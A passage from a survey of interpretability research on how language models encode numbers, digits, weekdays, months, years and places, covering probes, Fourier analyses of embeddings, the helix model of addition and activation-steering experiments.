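The scale also depends on the method. When AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced PCA with a technique that finds the direction most related to the number itself, β rose to between 1.15 and 14.87. They trust PCA more because it doesn't use the numbers' values to choose a direction. That is a good reason to prefer PCA for describing where the points vary most, but later layers can also use directions with little variance. In *NumerosityVLM* (2026), the first component of Qwen3-8B's activations for the numbers from 1 to 100 fits a logarithmic curve better than a straight line (*R*²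 of 0.95 against 0.70), but that component accounts for only 30% of the variance.

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes on LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B, using addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits. The probes predicted log<sub>2</sub>(*x*) instead of *x*, because ordinary regression is unstable over such a wide range. "Linearly" refers to the kind of probe, so the high correlations they found are compatible with a logarithmic scale, although AlQuabeh and colleagues cite the paper for the view that numbers are evenly spaced.

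The probes were also imprecise. In every layer, they came within 1% of the true number less than half the time, and probes with a hidden layer did no better. Mistral-7B answers most four-digit additions correctly, so it must have more exact information about the numbers than these probes found.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether Mistral-7B uses the probe's direction by pushing its activations along it in layers 14 to 19. This made the answer larger 73% of the time. They counted any larger answer as a success, so the result shows that the direction affects the answer's size but not that it works as a scale.

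Their patching experiment is more informative. Mistral-7B reads one digit per token. In the question 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activations at the 6 with those from the same position in 9999. A probe can read the number formed by the digits so far from this position, which is 56 in the original and 99 in the replacement. If the model used that value, it should have answered 11212, the sum of 9978 and 1234. Instead it answered 7212, the sum of 5978 and 1234. Only the hundreds digit had changed, so the model did not use the value the probe could read at that position.

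### A circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) started from the mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model stored numbers as noisy magnitudes, its answers should be slightly too high or too low. The model was also asked to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds, although a difference in the hundreds is much larger.

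They trained probes to place each digit *t* on a circle:

circle(*t*) = (cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10)).

On this circle, 0 is next to 9 and opposite 5. The digits of a number are separate constituents, but the possible values of each digit have an analogue order. The units digit of 47 is a tenth of a turn from that of 48 and half a turn from that of 42.

After training on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000, the probes got every base-10 digit right for 91% of the remaining numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, they succeeded no more than 20% of the time. Probes that placed whole numbers on one circle with 2,000 positions were right for less than 1%. Llama 3 8B has a single token for each number up to 999, so the tokens don't show the digits.

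Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the circles by moving one digit halfway round its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, and having the model complete "375+0=". The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and a close one in about half. Trying to produce the same numbers by moving along the linear probe's direction worked less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, although the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also has other information about the number.

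### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They used a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the activations repeat at different intervals as the number increases. In GPT-J it had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component was close to a straight line from 0 to 99. They combined the two patterns in one formula for the activation vector of a number *a*:

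**h**(*a*) = *C* [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*<sub>1</sub>), sin(2π*a*/*T*<sub>1</sub>), …, cos(2π*a*/*T*<sub>4</sub>), sin(2π*a*/*T*<sub>4</sub>)]<sup>T</sup>,

with periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The fitted matrix *C* turns these nine quantities into an activation vector. With only one period, the points would form an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase where *a* sets both the height and the angle. With four periods, a number has one height and a position on four circles. For example, 47 is at 7/10 of a turn on the circle of period 10 and 47/100 on the circle of period 100. On the circle of period 2, every odd number is at half a turn.

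To test whether the model uses this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a problem with a different first number, then replaced that number's activations with those the helix predicts for the original number. They measured how much this raised the model's score (its logit) for the original answer. For comparison, they also patched in the real activations, the circles without the straight line, nine principal components, and a ninth-degree polynomial in *a*.

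| Task in GPT-J | Real activations | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
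| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, most of the effect comes from the circles, and the straight line adds only 0.38. The polynomial can closely follow a line or a slow wave over this range, but not waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and it recovers less than half the effect. This is good evidence that GPT-J needs the fast waves to add. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any data. But the principal components did better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation, so the activations for numbers must contain something else that these tasks use.

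### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the models add by rotating around the circles, a method known as the Clock algorithm. To add 27 and 35 on the circle of period 10, the model turns 7/10 of the way round and then another 5/10, which ends at 2/10, so the sum ends in 2. On the circle of period 100, turns of 27/100 and 35/100 end at 62/100. Unlike written addition, this requires no carrying. However, 62 and 162 have the same position on all four circles, so distinguishing them requires the straight line or other information.

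In GPT-J, they trace four steps:

1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads (parts of the attention mechanism that copy information between tokens), mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both helices to the last token.
3. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18, which process each token separately, produce a helix for *a* + *b*.
4. Layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

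At some layers, patching in the fitted helix for the sum restored the answer better than 27 principal components did. The least certain step is the third. To combine two angles, a network could use the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

which requires multiplying coordinates of the two helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the model does this, and they note that small networks can also learn other ways to add on circles.

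Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, located this step more precisely in Llama 3.1 8B. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's feed-forward neurons. These neurons fall into clusters, each of which computes the sum for a different period. The model uses the same neurons for questions about dates, even though it has a separate circle for the months. When the researchers patched activations from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, which is six plus August's number, 8.

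Sometimes the model output 114. This mistake makes sense if the patched activations represent the sum only on circles with periods up to 100, because 14 and 114 have the same position on all of them. Counting these answers, the patch produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases.

They also trained probes on addition problems alone to read a sum's position on each circle, then steered the model by changing these positions. This moved its answers about months, weekdays and hours towards the new sum. The steering required waves ten times their normal size, so it is weaker evidence than the patching, which used activations from real runs.

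### Waves shared by different models

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) studies embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. Each number has only one embedding, so a probe has to be tested on numbers missing from its training data. The paper's probe compares an embedding with sine and cosine waves whose values are known in advance for every number. It can therefore recognise the embedding of 47 without having been trained on it, provided the embeddings of all numbers follow the same waves.

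This probe was almost perfectly accurate in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models tested, which had between 1 and 72 billion parameters. It consistently beat probes that assumed a linear scale, a logarithmic scale or binary digits. Shuffling the embeddings among the numbers reduced its accuracy to zero.

In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread the numbers 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of these numbers until the probe read them correctly, and the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The experiment is small, but it suggests that the model adds more accurately when a number's embedding fits the waves.

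OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern, yet it got only 0.05% of additions wrong. It may form waves in its later layers, or it may add in another way.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models. Representational similarity analysis gave higher correlations between models for number embeddings than for other tokens. The number embeddings also had the same 63 strongest frequencies in all eight models. Štefánik and colleagues chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff with perfect agreement, which makes that agreement less impressive, but other tokens agreed less at the same cutoff.

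The waves also persist inside the models. A probe trained on all but one of a model's layers could read numbers almost perfectly from the layer left out, unless that layer was near the beginning or end of the model. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, Štefánik and colleagues steered it towards the wave pattern for the right one. In the best cases, this corrected 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors, though they tuned the steering strength separately for each layer.

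### Logarithmic distances without the matching ability

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared logarithmic and linear scales across three kinds of magnitude. The main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Cacioli recorded their activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

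For each layer, Cacioli correlated the dissimilarity matrix with two predictions. The dissimilarity of *x* and *y* should grow with |*x* − *y*| on a linear scale and with |log *x* − log *y*| on a logarithmic scale, where 1 and 10 are as far apart as 100 and 1,000. The logarithmic prediction correlated more strongly with the matrix in all 96 combinations of two models, three domains and 16 layers, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.96. For numbers in Llama's best layers, the correlations were 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic prediction and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one.

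Log-magnitude explained 55% to 63% of the variance in distances, and digit count explained 8% to 15%. Cacioli concludes that digit structure is real but less important than magnitude. However, digit count treats 37 and 82 as the same because both have two digits, so it can't test for Levy and Geva's circles. The choice of numbers would also hide the circle for the units digit, because 16 of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards end in 0. Cacioli did not test for periodic patterns, because the plan was to do so only if the other scales fitted poorly, and they fitted well.

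Cacioli also asked the models which of two quantities was larger, with the quantities written in forms such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama got 78.5% right and did better when the ratio between the quantities was greater, as people do. But for durations and distances, both models scored between 47% and 50%, no better than guessing, despite the logarithmic geometry.

The questions mixed units, which may explain this result. The models' activations were more similar for different quantities in the same unit than for equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes. The models may therefore be able to compare magnitudes but not convert units. Cacioli had planned to use a single unit if this happened, but did not run that version. Grouping by unit could also account for part of the logarithmic geometry, since seconds, minutes and hours increase in size.

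Cacioli moved activations along a direction that predicted log-magnitude and measured the change in the probability of the model's answer. In layer 5 of Llama, the change was 0.028, or 4.1 times the effect of random directions. In layer 23, where the geometry was clearest, it was only 1.2 times the effect of random directions. The contrast between layers was much weaker in Mistral, where the ratios were 2.9 and 2.3.

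Cacioli's result shows that the layer with the clearest geometry is not always the best place to intervene. Cacioli also concludes that the layers with the clearest geometry do not do the comparison, but there are two other possible explanations. With 26 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, infinitely many directions predict magnitude perfectly, and layer 23 may use a different one from the one tested. The information may also have moved to another token by that layer. In Mistral-7B, Zhu and colleagues could change a sum by intervening on the number's own tokens mainly before layer 14. After layer 20, they could change it mainly through the last token.

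### What a Fourier spike measures

The peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 have a similar problem. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined how much such peaks reveal about number embeddings. For embeddings **e**(0) to **e**(*N* − 1), the Fourier transform at frequency ν is

**F**<sub>ν</sub> = (1/√*N*) Σ<sub>*n*</sub> **e**(*n*) e<sup>−2πiν*n*</sup>.

The squared length of **F**<sub>ν</sub> is the power at frequency ν. It is large when the embeddings vary in a wave that repeats every 1/ν numbers. A "spike" at period 10 means the power at ν = 1/10 is higher than at neighbouring frequencies.

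Fu and colleagues found these spikes in transformers, in networks with other designs, and in older word vectors. They also found the spikes without using any model, by replacing each number with how often it occurs in the training text. A likely reason is that people write round numbers more often than others.

A representation that repeats every ten numbers is not necessarily enough for arithmetic. For example, suppose we assign 1 to every number that ends in 0, and 0 to every other number. This pattern repeats every ten numbers, but it gives 3 and 7 the same value.

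Their theorem makes this precise. We group the numbers by their remainder *r* after division by *T*, where *T* divides *N*. Let **μ**<sub>*r*</sub> be the average embedding of group *r* and **μ** the average of all the embeddings. Let Φ<sub>*T*</sub> be the total power at the frequencies 1/*T*, 2/*T*, …, (*T* − 1)/*T*. Then

Φ<sub>*T*</sub>/*N* = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*r*</sub> ‖**μ**<sub>*r*</sub> − **μ**‖².

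The power therefore depends only on how far apart the group averages are. If the power at these frequencies is zero, the averages coincide. The best weights for a logistic regression probe are then all zero, so the probe can predict the remainder no better than chance.

Fu and colleagues state this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. Suppose the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 have the values −1, −1 and 2, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 all have the value 0. Both groups average 0, but a cutoff at −0.5 correctly classifies five of the six numbers as even or odd.

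To prove that power is not sufficient, they construct an embedding with just one dimension:

*e*(*n*) = *A*(*n* mod *T*) + *B*⌊*n*/*T*⌋.

The first term depends on the remainder when *n* is divided by *T*, and the second on how many times *T* fits into *n*. If *T* = 10, *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.001, the number 47 is at 7.004, 97 is at 7.009 and 48 is at 8.004. Among the numbers from 0 to 999, all those ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, and a linear classifier can identify the last digit of every number.

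If *B* = 10 instead, *e*(*n*) is *n*. The second term has the same average in every group, so changing *B* doesn't affect the differences between the group averages, and hence doesn't affect Φ<sub>10</sub>. But the last digits now run from 0 to 9 repeatedly along the line. A linear classifier for ten categories can only cut the line into ten intervals, and a long interval contains every digit about equally often, so the classifier's accuracy can't exceed 10.9%.

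An ordinary number line can thus have as much power at these frequencies as a code with a readable last digit, but it has no visible spike because the neighbouring frequencies have similar power. Fu and colleagues also plot an intermediate case, with *A* = 5 and *B* = 31, that has a spike even though the classifier does little better than chance.

The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on the same 10 billion tokens. They scored linear probes by Cohen's kappa,

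κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*)/(1 − 1/*T*),

which is 0 for guessing and 1, or 100%, for perfect accuracy. For the last digit, the transformer reached a kappa of 85%, which corresponds to about 87% accuracy. The LSTM had more power at period 10, but its probes were at chance. Its embeddings varied so much within each group that the groups overlapped. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, its kappa rose to 39%.

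They then changed the transformer's training data. When they replaced every number in the text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies, the spikes remained but kappa fell to chance. When they kept realistic sequences of numbers but put them into unrelated texts, kappa fell to 29%. Number frequencies are therefore enough to produce spikes, but a transformer learns a readable last digit from the contexts where numbers occur.

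This weakens any argument for a periodic code that relies on the spectrum alone. It doesn't undermine Kantamneni and Tegmark's case for addition, which also uses evidence from patching. Fu and colleagues also read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. They could read remainders after division by 3 in Llama 3 8B, and by 7 in DeepSeek-V3 (kappa 84%). Circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 can't provide remainders after division by 3 or 7, so the helix is not a complete description of the embeddings.

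### One code or several

Several of these findings describe parts of the same code. Levy and Geva's circle for the units is the helix's circle of period 10, and their circle for the tens is hard to distinguish from the helix's circle of period 100. On a true circle for the tens digit, digits are 36 degrees apart, and all the numbers from 30 to 39 are at 108 degrees. On the circle of period 100, each number is 3.6 degrees further on than the last, so 30 is at 108 degrees and 39 is at 140.4. If a linear probe rotates this circle back by 16.2 degrees, every number from 30 to 39 falls within 16.2 degrees of 108. That is less than half the gap between digits, so they all round to 3, and the same holds for the other tens. A probe for the tens digit could therefore be perfectly accurate even if the network had no separate tens digit.

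The pattern of errors doesn't settle whether a model uses separate digits or smooth circles either. A model with smooth circles can also be wrong by exactly 10, if it reads the last digit correctly from the circle of period 10 but is slightly off on the circle of period 100. The two formats still make different operations easy, since only separate digits require carrying. Researchers could test which format a model uses by checking whether 39 is closer to 40 than to 30 on the circle for the tens, as it would be if the circle were smooth.

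Waves can also represent magnitude. A wave that repeats only every thousand numbers changes slowly, so nearby numbers have similar values. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Tianyi Zhou and colleagues, which found that the feed-forward layers used slow waves to approximate the size of an answer, while the attention layers used fast waves to work out remainders. The number lines found by PCA and RSA may mostly reflect the slow waves, while the digit probes detect the fast ones.

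Findings on the shape of the line still conflict. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the first principal component was nearly straight from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, whereas *NumerosityVLM* reports a logarithmic curve from 1 to 100 in Qwen3-8B. The ranges are almost the same, so the difference must come from something else, such as the model, layer or prompt.

The evidence that models use these patterns is strongest for the waves in addition, where patching has predictable effects in several models. The evidence for the number line is weaker. Pushing activations along it makes sums larger and, in early layers, has a small effect on comparisons. Results for comparisons, which we might expect to depend on magnitude more than addition does, differ with the way the numbers are written. When Llama 3 8B compared quantities in mixed forms such as "three dozen", its accuracy rose with the ratio between them.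 When Levy and Geva gave it numerals differing in one digit, it made more mistakes if they differed in the hundreds digit than if they differed in the units digit.

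## Weekdays, years and places in language models

Days of the week and months repeat in a cycle, years follow one another without repeating, and places vary in two dimensions. If a language model's activations mirrored these structures, days and months would form loops, years an open line, and places a surface. Researchers have found all three shapes in language models, but for most of them the evidence that the model uses the shape is much weaker than the evidence that the shape exists.

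### Coordinates from place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of almost 40,000 places worldwide through the Llama 2 models. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and trained linear probes on it to predict the place's latitude and longitude. They also trained linear probes in the same way to predict the coordinates of places in the United States and New York City, the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of newspaper headlines.

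On names they weren't trained on, the probes for Llama 2 70B explained 91% of the variance in location for places around the world, 86% for the United States and 36% for New York. For the three sets of dates, they explained 84%, 89% and 75% of the variance. Probes with a hidden layer did at most 1.5 percentage points better.

The predicted coordinates form a recognisable map of the world when plotted, but the arrangement of countries could come from the probe's weights rather than the model's activations. Suppose the model had a separate direction for each country, with a value of 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A probe could predict latitude by giving the direction for France a weight of 46 and the direction for Japan a weight of 36. With weights like these for every country's latitude and longitude, it would put every place at the centre of its country, even though the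 activations for France would be no more similar to those for Spain than to those for Japan.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. This share is 0.5 for random guesses. For the 70B model, it was 0.07 when the training data included other places in the same country and 0.16 when the data didn't. Probes usually put a left-out country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance.

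This result counts against a plain list of countries, which would give the probe no information about a missing one. But Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result, since a direction for southern Europe would help to place Spain. They suspect that the model represents a place as a mixture of nearby reference points, at several scales. Leaving out a century of historical figures made almost no difference (0.119 instead of 0.115), so the evidence that the model represents an ordered quantity is stronger for dates than for places.

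Much of this information is available without a language model. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) trained probes on older word vectors, which are learned entirely from which words occur near each other and are the same in every sentence. Probes given the average of the vectors for the words in a name scored 0.48 to 0.66 for places and 0.54 to 0.65 for historical figures, where 1 is perfect.

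The evidence that Llama 2 uses the information comes mainly from single neurons. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in the 7B model whose activation rises with release date. Fixing that activation at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19" changed the decade it predicted for a song, a film and a book, so the model uses a quantity that tracks time. The experiment did not require the model to compare two dates or two places.

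### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for shapes without deciding in advance what they should represent. They grouped directions found by sparse autoencoders that pointed similar ways, then plotted the part of the activations each group accounted for. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and the plot for another showed the same for the months.

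They argue that such a circle is a single two-dimensional feature. Latitude and longitude can vary separately, so a model could represent them as two features, each with its own direction. On a circle, however, the horizontal position limits the vertical one. At the far right, for example, the height must be zero, and no rotation of the axes makes the two coordinates independent.

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether the models use the circles. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday prompts and 143 of the 144 month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having them is not enough to do the arithmetic.

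In Mistral and Llama, they then edited the activation at the day's token, moving its position on the circle to that of another day and setting everything else to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a question about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

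Feucht and colleagues traced sums about dates in Llama 3.1 8B to the neurons that do ordinary addition. They found that the model does not use the calendar circles to add, although models seem to add numbers by rotating around the circles for numbers. Llama combines the month and the number at the last token in layer 18. Probes could find the circle at the month's own token throughout the model, but they could not reliably find one for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

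At layer 18, the model also still distinguishes between sums that lead to the same month. Sums of 3 and 15 both give March, but patching activations from the two kinds of question into an addition problem made the model output different numbers. On questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the patch still produced the right sum (30 in this case) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month, which for 30 is June.

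This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues. Later layers use the position on the circle to identify the month in the question, and changing that position changes the answer. But those layers could convert each of the twelve positions to a number separately, without using the fact that April lies between March and May.

### Why months form a circle

The circles may come from the training text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives them from how often words occur together. The proof is for word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from these frequencies alone.

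Let *P<sub>i</sub>* be how often word *i* occurs, and *P<sub>ij</sub>* how often words *i* and *j* occur near each other. The quantity

*M<sub>ij</sub>* = (*P<sub>ij</sub>* − *P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>*) / ½(*P<sub>ij</sub>* + *P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>*)

is zero when two words meet as often as chance predicts and positive when they meet more often. Training leads to vectors whose dot products match this table as closely as the number of dimensions allows, so **w**<sub>*i*</sub> · **w**<sub>*j*</sub> ≈ *M<sub>ij</sub>*.

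Now number the months from 0 to 11, and assume that *M<sub>ij</sub>* depends only on the interval between them. January and February then have the same value as November and December, and we can write *M<sub>ij</sub>* = *c*(*j* − *i*), counting intervals round the calendar. Each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes it a circulant matrix. If we multiply this matrix by a wave that goes through *k* cycles a year, we get

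Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *M<sub>ij</sub>* cos(2π*kj*/12) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *c*(*d*) cos(2π*k*(*i* + *d*)/12) = λ<sub>*k*</sub> cos(2π*ki*/12),

where λ<sub>*k*</sub> = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *c*(*d*) cos(2π*kd*/12). The last step works because an interval of *d* months counts the same forwards and backwards, so the sine terms cancel. The matrix has only multiplied the wave by a number, which means that the wave is an eigenvector and λ<sub>*k*</sub> its eigenvalue. The same holds for the sine wave.

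The eigenvectors, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, supply the coordinates of the word vectors. After we subtract the average, the vector for month *i* starts with

√(λ<sub>1</sub>/6) cos(2π*i*/12), √(λ<sub>1</sub>/6) sin(2π*i*/12), √(λ<sub>2</sub>/6) cos(4π*i*/12), √(λ<sub>2</sub>/6) sin(4π*i*/12).

The first two coordinates put the months on a circle.

We can check this by hand with the four seasons. Let *c* be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. Then λ<sub>1</sub> is 1 and λ<sub>2</sub> is 0, so the seasons lie at the corners of a square, each 0.71 from the centre. Their dot products are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which are the values of *c* minus their average of 0.5.

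The circle is the most prominent shape because months that are close together co-occur more often than months that are far apart. Karkada and colleagues find that the frequency of co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between the months. The symmetry alone does not guarantee that prominence. If λ<sub>2</sub> were larger than λ<sub>1</sub>, the two strongest components would go round twice a year and put January and July at the same point.

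### Years, places and seasonal words

Years don't wrap around, so the matrix for years is not circulant. If its entries fall off exponentially with the distance between years, Karkada and colleagues can still solve for the eigenvectors. These are also waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles over the period. The years lie on an open curve. Its first component changes steadily from the earliest year to the latest, the second bends the curve into an arch, and the later ones add ripples. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) recovers such a curve from Llama 2 7B, using the release dates that Gurnee and Tegmark collected.

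This explains why a linear probe can read a date from a curve. The curve's components are waves, and a weighted sum of them can approximate a straight line that rises with the year. In the idealised model, the squared error of the best probe shrinks in proportion to 1/*r* for dates and 1/√*r* for places on a map, where *r* is the number of components the probe uses. Gurnee and Tegmark's high scores therefore don't show that the language model has one axis for time or two for space. The idealised model has no exact solution for the 48 contiguous American states, because they are not evenly spaced. But their strongest components also vary slowly across the map, both in word embeddings and in language models.

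Karkada and colleagues then removed the statistics that their derivation starts from. They took co-occurrence data for 25,000 words from the English Wikipedia and deleted the entries for pairs of months. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in order around a circle. (They left out May, which is also a verb.)

The circle survives deleting the pairs of months because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. December and January end up close together because they occur near similar words. If *N* words vary with the season, the eigenvalues for the yearly waves grow in proportion to *N*, while the deletion affects only 144 entries. In another test, a few seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

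The same reasoning covers other symmetries. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, prove a version for any finite group (a finite set of reversible changes that can follow one another) and for rotations of a sphere. One of their examples uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. How often two chords occur together is roughly unchanged if we transpose both or turn both upside down, and this symmetry accounts for 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence table. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for the major chords and one for the minor, and the learned vectors match almost exactly (average cosine 0.98).

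Their other new case is the night sky. Earlier research reported that language models arrange stars and other celestial objects on a sphere, according to their positions in the sky. Storan and colleagues re-examined seven models and found both the sphere and the higher-frequency waves their theory predicts in five of them. They also found a weaker version of this pattern in word vectors from just four astronomy books.

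These proofs apply to word embeddings, and the evidence that they extend to language models is that the same shapes appear in both. A language model also adjusts its vectors to the context, which the theory leaves out. For instance, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the vectors for the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer. Still, the results make the shapes weaker evidence about format, because we would expect a circle of months from any system that compresses these word frequencies, whatever it then does with them.

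### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked whether the shape of the activations also governs what a model outputs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded its activations in layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages in calendar order.

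They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities for the seven days, plus one for all other tokens. The distance between two outputs **p** and **q** was

*d* = (1/√2) √ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (√*p<sub>i</sub>* − √*q<sub>i</sub>*)².

The output curve is a loop too, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to its neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues then compared distances along the output curve with distances between activations, measured both along the activation curve and in a straight line.

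They also steered the model from one answer to another by both routes and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve on each. A distance of 0 means that every output resembled one the model produces without steering.

| | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
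| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Part of the 0.99 correlation along the curves comes from using the calendar to draw them. Both curves join their points in calendar order, so the distances along them would agree even if the points themselves had no order, as with the path through the one-hot code.

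The straight-line correlations suggest that the shape is not a simple circle, and they don't depend on how the activations are joined. If days were evenly spaced on a flat circle, the straight-line distance between two days would correlate at about 0.99 with the number of steps between them. For months, the correlation would be about 0.97. Wurgaft and colleagues found 0.89 for days and 0.53 for months.

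Steering gives stronger evidence. Steering along the curve moves the most likely answer through the neighbouring days in order. Steering along a straight line makes it jump between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated token is sometimes more likely than any of the days. This would not happen if the days lay on a flat circle and only the angle mattered, because a straight line from Tuesday to Friday also crosses the directions of Wednesday and Thursday. So by layer 28, the days must also differ in directions outside the plane of the circle.

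The curve runs through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday, so we would expect steering to those points to produce those answers. In a second experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path followed the activation curve fairly well (an *R*² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line). For ages, the fit was poorer (0.47, compared with 0.24).

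They also tested a map that the model could not have learned in training. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 by 5 grid and gave the model a long list of these words in the order that a random walk visited them. The activations came to form a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Steering along one dimension of the sheet moved the predicted position up or down while leaving its column almost unchanged, and steering along the other moved it sideways. The model had built a two-dimensional layout from the prompt, and its predictions depended on position in that layout.

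These experiments show that the activation at one point in the network controls the answer, and that nearby activations lead to similar answers. They don't show that any operation in the network uses the distance between two activations. Each run has only one activation for the answer, which the researchers change. In Shea's terms, the experiments show that the code is organised, but not that it is a structural representation.

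### Between Monday and Tuesday

A curve through the seven weekday averages also contains points between the days, and Engels and colleagues found some evidence that these points are meaningful. In Mistral 7B, the activation for "very early on Monday" was shifted towards Sunday and the one for "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated and extended these tests, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They steered smoothly around the ring at the day's own token in layer 2, before most of the computation. The output changed in roughly seven steps, staying nearly constant around each day and shifting quickly in between. Steering in layer 28 gave a smoother change, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. At that depth the activation is already close to an answer, and moving it changes the output probabilities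 almost directly.

They found no sign that the gaps between days on the ring represent times of day. Naming an hour moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees round the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it about as far. When the model predicted the hour of a train's departure, steering halfway to the next day changed its prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside the ring.

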